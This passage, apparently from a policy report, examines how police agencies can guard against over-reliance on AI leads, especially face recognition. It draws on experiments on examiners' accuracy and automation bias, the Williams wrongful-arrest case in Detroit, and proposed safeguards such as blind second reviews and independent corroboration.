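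Even a well-run test covers only the first few hours of use. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Analysts' habits may change and the supplier may update the model, so the agency should repeat the test after about three months and whenever the model or the display changes significantly.

### What to keep measuring in service

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task, in which one condition for success is that the overseers can notice the relevant cues. Individual analysts are badly placed to notice a gradual change in their own habits, and lack of attention, motivation or training can make it worse. Someone with access to the whole unit's figures should therefore review at least:

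- the precision of each type of lead, and the share that analysts pursue
- the share of leads pursued without opening any underlying record
- the time spent on each lead, set against the size of the queue
- later findings on a random sample of dropped leads
- differences between groups of travellers or districts in how often the tool flags people and how often analysts agree
- acceptance of known wrong leads placed in the queue

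Placing known wrong leads in the queue is the most direct check on over-reliance, because it does not depend on feedback from other authorities. Suppose a unit places 20 such leads in its queue each month, staff accepted 30% of them when the tool came into use, and ten or more acceptances in a month trigger an alarm. If the acceptance rate has not changed, the alarm will go off by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate has risen to 45%, the alarm has a 41% chance of going off in any one month and about a 79% chance of going off at least once in three months.

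The explanation, a heavier workload or a new supervisor could each cause an alarm. To find out whether the explanation is responsible, the agency would have to repeat the comparison of leads with and without it. Hiding explanations on live leads would give the most realistic comparison, but past cases are safer because analysts may need the explanation to interpret the output, and a mistake on a live lead could harm real people.

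## Handling a lead once the tool has produced it

After testing its display, an agency still has to decide who looks at a lead, in what order, and what must happen before anyone acts on it. The best evidence on these choices comes from face recognition, where psychologists have measured how people review results and American lawsuits have documented what happened after several incorrect matches.

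### What the examiner sees

A face search starts with the probe image, the investigator's picture of an unknown person. King (2024) explained in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, written on behalf of a man wrongly arrested in Detroit, that the software returns a list of candidates and that nobody should expect a positive identification from it.

The length of the candidate list can be adjusted. The New York police system returned 200 or more candidates, according to a 2019 affidavit published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL, 2019). Only some agencies show the similarity scores. Some image-matching tools can also add a heat map of the areas that look alike.

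If the list shows 200 different people, at least 199 of them are innocent. If the offender has no photograph in the database, the software will still fill the list, and all 200 will be innocent. The top candidate may just be the closest lookalike, especially when the probe image is dark, blurred or taken from an angle.

A trained examiner reduces the tool's list of candidates to one name or none. The investigator who receives the name may never see the other candidates, and so may miss much of the information that could cast doubt on the lead.

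### How well people review candidate lists

Australian passport staff use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested these staff on realistic lists of eight faces, which the software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose the matching face or say that none matched.

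The 24 officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. Anyone who answered "no match" to every list would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They chose a wrong face less often than the others but were just as likely to answer "no match" when the applicant was on the list.

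Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already found no benefit from experience. In that study, officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the cards that showed someone else.

Good software makes the examiner's task harder because it fills the list with the closest lookalikes among a million people. A larger database, such as the German police's, contains even closer ones. The Australian results don't transfer directly to criminal investigations, where examiners have more than 18 seconds but often much worse pictures. The software tested is also more than ten years old. White and colleagues suspected that examiners might perform worse in daily work than in the test, because true matches are rare there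 and people tend to miss rare targets.

### What the software's verdict does to the examiner

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of similar faces showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw each pair with the label "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

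| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers wanted to see before answering "same", but had no clear effect on how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. A label from a human had as much influence as one from a computer, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people distrusted people's ability to identify someone, while 8% of those asked about computers distrusted a computer's.

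Giving weight to a source that is usually right can be sensible, and the volunteers could not know that these labels were worthless. But an agency may mistakenly count the software's result and the examiner's judgement as independent evidence when the judgement partly repeats the result.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. The labels affected people's answers even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied on the algorithm more when masks hid part of the face. A cap or a shadow in camera footage might have the same effect.

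*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on face-matching software when they were hurried. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that such software helped people notice rare impostors, as border guards must, but could also bias users' judgement. Both papers concern pairs of faces, so they provide less evidence about long candidate lists.

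Only one study has tested heat maps in a tool built for investigators. The tool, TraffickCam, helps analysts find the hotel where someone took a photograph, such as a photograph from an online advertisement linked to human trafficking. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 people on a university campus to identify hotel rooms using TraffickCam. About half could open a heat map of the areas that made two rooms look alike.

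The heat map had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or confidence overall. On the hard images, people with it averaged 0.69 and people without it averaged 0.63, on a scale where 1 means ranking the right hotel first. The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Wazzan and colleagues excluded seven people who had the heat map but never opened it, which weakens the randomised comparison.

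In one of their examples, the heat map highlighted the bed scarves in two rooms as similar, but the scarves had different stripes, and the lamps outside the highlighted area also differed. The same risk applies to faces, because a similarity map directs attention to the reasons for a match, while an examiner often needs to look for a difference that rules it out.

### From a match to an arrest in Detroit

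Robert Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him. Most of the details come from his allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). No court ruled on them, because Detroit settled in 2024 without admitting liability. The city also agreed to change how its police use facial recognition, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

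1. On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop. The cameras filmed him from above, with a cap shading his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds.
2. On 8 March 2019, after five months without any investigation, a detective requested a face search using a dim, blurred still from the footage.
3. On 11 March, the Michigan State Police returned a report naming Williams, based on an expired driving licence. It left out the similarity score and the other candidates. The state also held a newer licence photograph of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match. A notice in capitals warned that the report was neither a positive identification nor grounds for arrest.
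4. On 30 July, another detective, who had failed to get shop staff to take part in a line-up, showed six photographs to a security consultant. She had not been in the shop and had only watched the same footage. The police had told her about the match, and she compared the photographs with a still from the video. She chose Williams.
5. The same day, the detective requested a warrant, writing that face recognition "came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams". He did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved the request.
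6. In late August, a prosecutor and then a magistrate authorised the arrest.
7. On 9 January 2020, officers arrested Williams at home in front of his family. They held him for about 30 hours.

The police openly treated the lead as an identification in the warrant request, but they had already made the decisive mistake at the line-up. Their only evidence against Williams was his resemblance to a man in a blurred picture. They asked someone who knew the man only from that picture whether Williams resembled him, and counted her answer as confirmation.

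A heat map almost certainly could not have prevented the arrest, since the two faces presumably were similar by the software's measure. A fuller report might have helped. If the detective had seen the other candidates and read that a more recent photograph of Williams had not matched, he would have had two specific reasons for doubt. The missing second match was worth investigating, particularly because many algorithms become less accurate when two photographs are six or more years apart, according to the affidavit published by NACDL. It didn't prove that the lead was wrong, because a poor probe image can match one photograph of the right person and not another.

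However, the detective did not act on the prominent warning he already had, so he might have ignored further details too. A rule against putting anyone in a line-up because of a face match alone would have stopped the case at step 4, whatever the report contained.

The line-up would have been unsafe even with a real eyewitness, because the software selects a person for looking like the offender, and a witness with a good memory therefore has good reason to pick that person. According to Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested for a carjacking in Detroit, and her lawyers allege that the arrest followed this kind of line-up. The software matched the suspect with an eight-year-old police photograph of her, and the police used that photograph in the line-up, although they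 could have used the one on her recent driving licence.

In another Detroit case, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a detective searched with a distorted still from a phone video. Officers then arrested a man on his way to work and jailed him for more than two days. The ACLU of Maryland lists at least six American lawsuits over arrests that followed wrong matches. Biometric Update reported that all six people then known to have been misidentified were Black.

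### While the examiner compares faces

The examiner should first study the probe image alone and note which features are visible and whether it is good enough to search with. The software should then show the candidates in random order without scores, and the examiner should record an opinion of each before seeing the ranking.

The best-known evidence for judging before seeing the machine's advice comes from outside policing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", design features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 participants did a nutrition task with help from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with displaying an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings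 to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

The main drawback is the time it takes. At a minute per face, an examiner needs over three hours to review 200 candidates and 20 minutes to review 20. A shorter list makes the method practical but is more likely to leave out the offender.

The examiner should see the score after recording a first view, since a low score is a good reason for caution. The Detroit detective never saw one. The investigator should get a broad band with its track record, such as "medium: one in 12 leads in this band proved right", because a raw score of 0.87 is easily mistaken for a probability. The evidence for this approach is indirect, as the labelling experiments show that a verdict sways people but did not test whether a delayed score or a band sways them less. Bands also require data on how earlier leads turned out.

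The display can also replace the recommendation with evidence for and against each hypothesis the examiner chooses to consider. Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 and called it "evaluative AI". A face search has at least three hypotheses: the candidate is the person in the picture, another candidate is, or the offender isn't in the database. Examiners can easily forget the third, because no face on the screen represents it.

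Miller's argument is mainly conceptual, and a similar display did not significantly improve accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Such a display also takes longer to read. For faces, it is probably most useful when it adds facts from outside the picture, such as the candidate's height or a more recent photograph.

### Before anyone acts on the lead

A second examiner should compare the images without knowing what the first one concluded. Howard and colleagues found that labels from humans swayed people as much as labels from computers, which supports keeping the first conclusion hidden. The AI Act's two-person rule requires separate verification but does not clearly require the second person to work blind. Detroit's rules require another examiner to "corroborate" the lead, but they don't require that examiner to work blind either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District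 of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) made Detroit's rules enforceable for four years.

The figures from the labelling experiment give a rough idea of the benefit. A single volunteer without a label wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different people. If two such volunteers both had to accept a pair, and their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly accept:

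0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6%

If the second volunteer knew that the first had answered "same", the figure would be 0.19 × 0.25, or about 4.8%. Real examiners would gain less from a second opinion, because the second examiner is likely to misjudge the same pairs as the first.

Besides adding a salary, requiring both volunteers to accept a match would cut the share of true matches they recognise from 70% to 49%. The agency should therefore send disagreements to a third examiner rather than drop them automatically. Passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%, so choosing reviewers by a test may help more than adding another reviewer. White and colleagues recommend such tests, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* examines how to select staff for this task.

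The investigator then needs independent corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on how the candidate looks. One check is whether the same evidence would probably have turned up against any other lookalike. A fingerprint match passes this check, but a line-up identification does not, because the witness is also judging by appearance.

Suppose 100 people become leads and ten of them are the offender in their case. In a line-up, witnesses might pick eight of those ten, but also 45 of the 90 innocent lookalikes. Among the people they pick, the share of offenders is:

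8 / (8 + 45) ≈ 15%

Suppose instead that location data puts nine of the ten offenders at the scene, and by coincidence two of the 90 others. The share is then:

9 / (9 + 2) ≈ 82%

Detroit now forbids its police to put someone in a photo line-up based on a face match alone. To arrest someone, officers need reliable evidence beyond the match and the line-up. The person running a photo line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness that the police used face recognition.

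Corroboration takes detectives' time and can intrude on innocent people, since phone records reveal far more about someone than a face search does. Investigators should therefore start with the evidence they already have. In the Williams case, the police could have checked a number plate in minutes. According to the complaint, they already had the plate from thefts at other shops that they believed the same thief had committed, and it had no connection to Williams.

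### Reasons and feedback

Whoever follows or rejects a lead should write down why, including the strongest fact on the other side. An officer who has to name a fact against the lead must at least look for one. The written reason also gives the defence and the court something to examine. There is little direct evidence that writing reasons improves police decisions, and people can write a reason to justify a choice they have already made, but writing one takes only a few minutes.

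The evidence for giving feedback is stronger. White and colleagues cite experiments in which people matched faces more accurately after learning whether their answers were right. The passport officers in their own study checked about 60 candidate lists a day but had not improved with years of practice. A likely reason is that they seldom found out which faces they had missed.

Feedback takes staff time, because someone has to find out how each lead turned out and tell the examiners. Detroit's police must report every week how many searches they ran and how many produced leads, but the rules do not expressly require them to count the leads that proved wrong. The settlement did order an audit of past cases in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face match. If the auditors found no independent evidence in a case, the police had to notify the prosecutor.

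### Do the steps slow work and become routine?

Police managers can reasonably object that all this takes too long. Ten extra minutes for each of the 313,500 face searches that German criminal investigators ran in 2025 would take about 52,000 hours, the work of some 33 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year each. Staff under that time pressure would soon record the checks as done without doing them.

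The Williams case supports the second half of this objection. The supervisor who approved the warrant request had no relevant experience and apparently added nothing to the investigation. Detroit has since added more approvals. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the police department on "three independent sign offs", which fits the two examiners and a supervisor in the current rules. Two commanders must also approve before an arrest. With five people signing, each can assume that another has looked closely.

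The workload falls sharply if the agency reserves the slowest steps for leads that someone wants to act on. The German searches produced roughly 24,000 identifications and leads. Spending half an hour on each would take about 12,000 hours, the equivalent of seven to eight full-time jobs. Time was hardly short in Detroit, where 15 months passed between the theft and the arrest. In an emergency, such as the search for a missing child, officers may have to visit an address before they have corroboration, but they can complete the record afterwards. Even then, the match alone should not justify an arrest.

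Box-ticking is hard to prevent, but a step that must produce a new fact, such as a blind second opinion or a check of custody records, is harder to fake than a signature. If time is short, an agency should cut approvals before it cuts those checks. It can also count how often the second examiner disagrees with the first. Examiners who never disagree in 500 difficult comparisons are probably not working independently. The agency can test whether they catch errors by placing known wrong matches in the queue.

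### A record for one lead

The lead form that Detroit adopted in the settlement covers the probe image and any changes to it, the number of candidates, other photographs of the same person, the reviewers' names and the grounds for an arrest. This invented record adds the examiners' separate views, the evidence against the match and the outcome.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Robbery of a phone shop, 14 March, 19:40. Detective A requested the search on 16 March. |
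| Probe image | Still from a ceiling camera. A cap shades the eyes and the face is turned to the left. Brightened once; original attached. |
| Search | 17 March, police photograph database, software version 7.2. It returned 20 candidates; full list saved. The offender may not be in the database. |
| First examiner, before seeing ranks or scores | Candidate K is a possible match. Nose and jaw are similar; ears and hairline are not visible. |
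| Software's result, shown afterwards | K ranked third, in the medium band. One in 12 earlier leads in this band proved right. |
| Other photographs of K | Two, from 2017 and 2024. Only the 2017 photograph appeared among the 20 candidates. |
| Second examiner, working blind | Inconclusive. The image is too dark to compare the eyes. |
| Third examiner, working blind | Possible match, low confidence. |
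| Evidence for | K lives two kilometres from the shop, as do about 40,000 other people. |
| Evidence against | The newer photograph did not match. The shop assistant described a man of about 1.70 m; K is 1.88 m tall. |
| Independent check | Custody records show K in a police cell in another town from 17:15 to 23:30 on 14 March. |
| Decision and reason | Dropped on 18 March by Detective A. K could not have been at the shop. The resemblance is real but the image is poor. |
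| Contact with witnesses | No line-up. Nobody showed the assistant K's photograph or mentioned the search. |
| Outcome and feedback | On 2 May, a fingerprint from the counter identified another man, who had no photograph in the database. All three examiners learned this on 4 May. |
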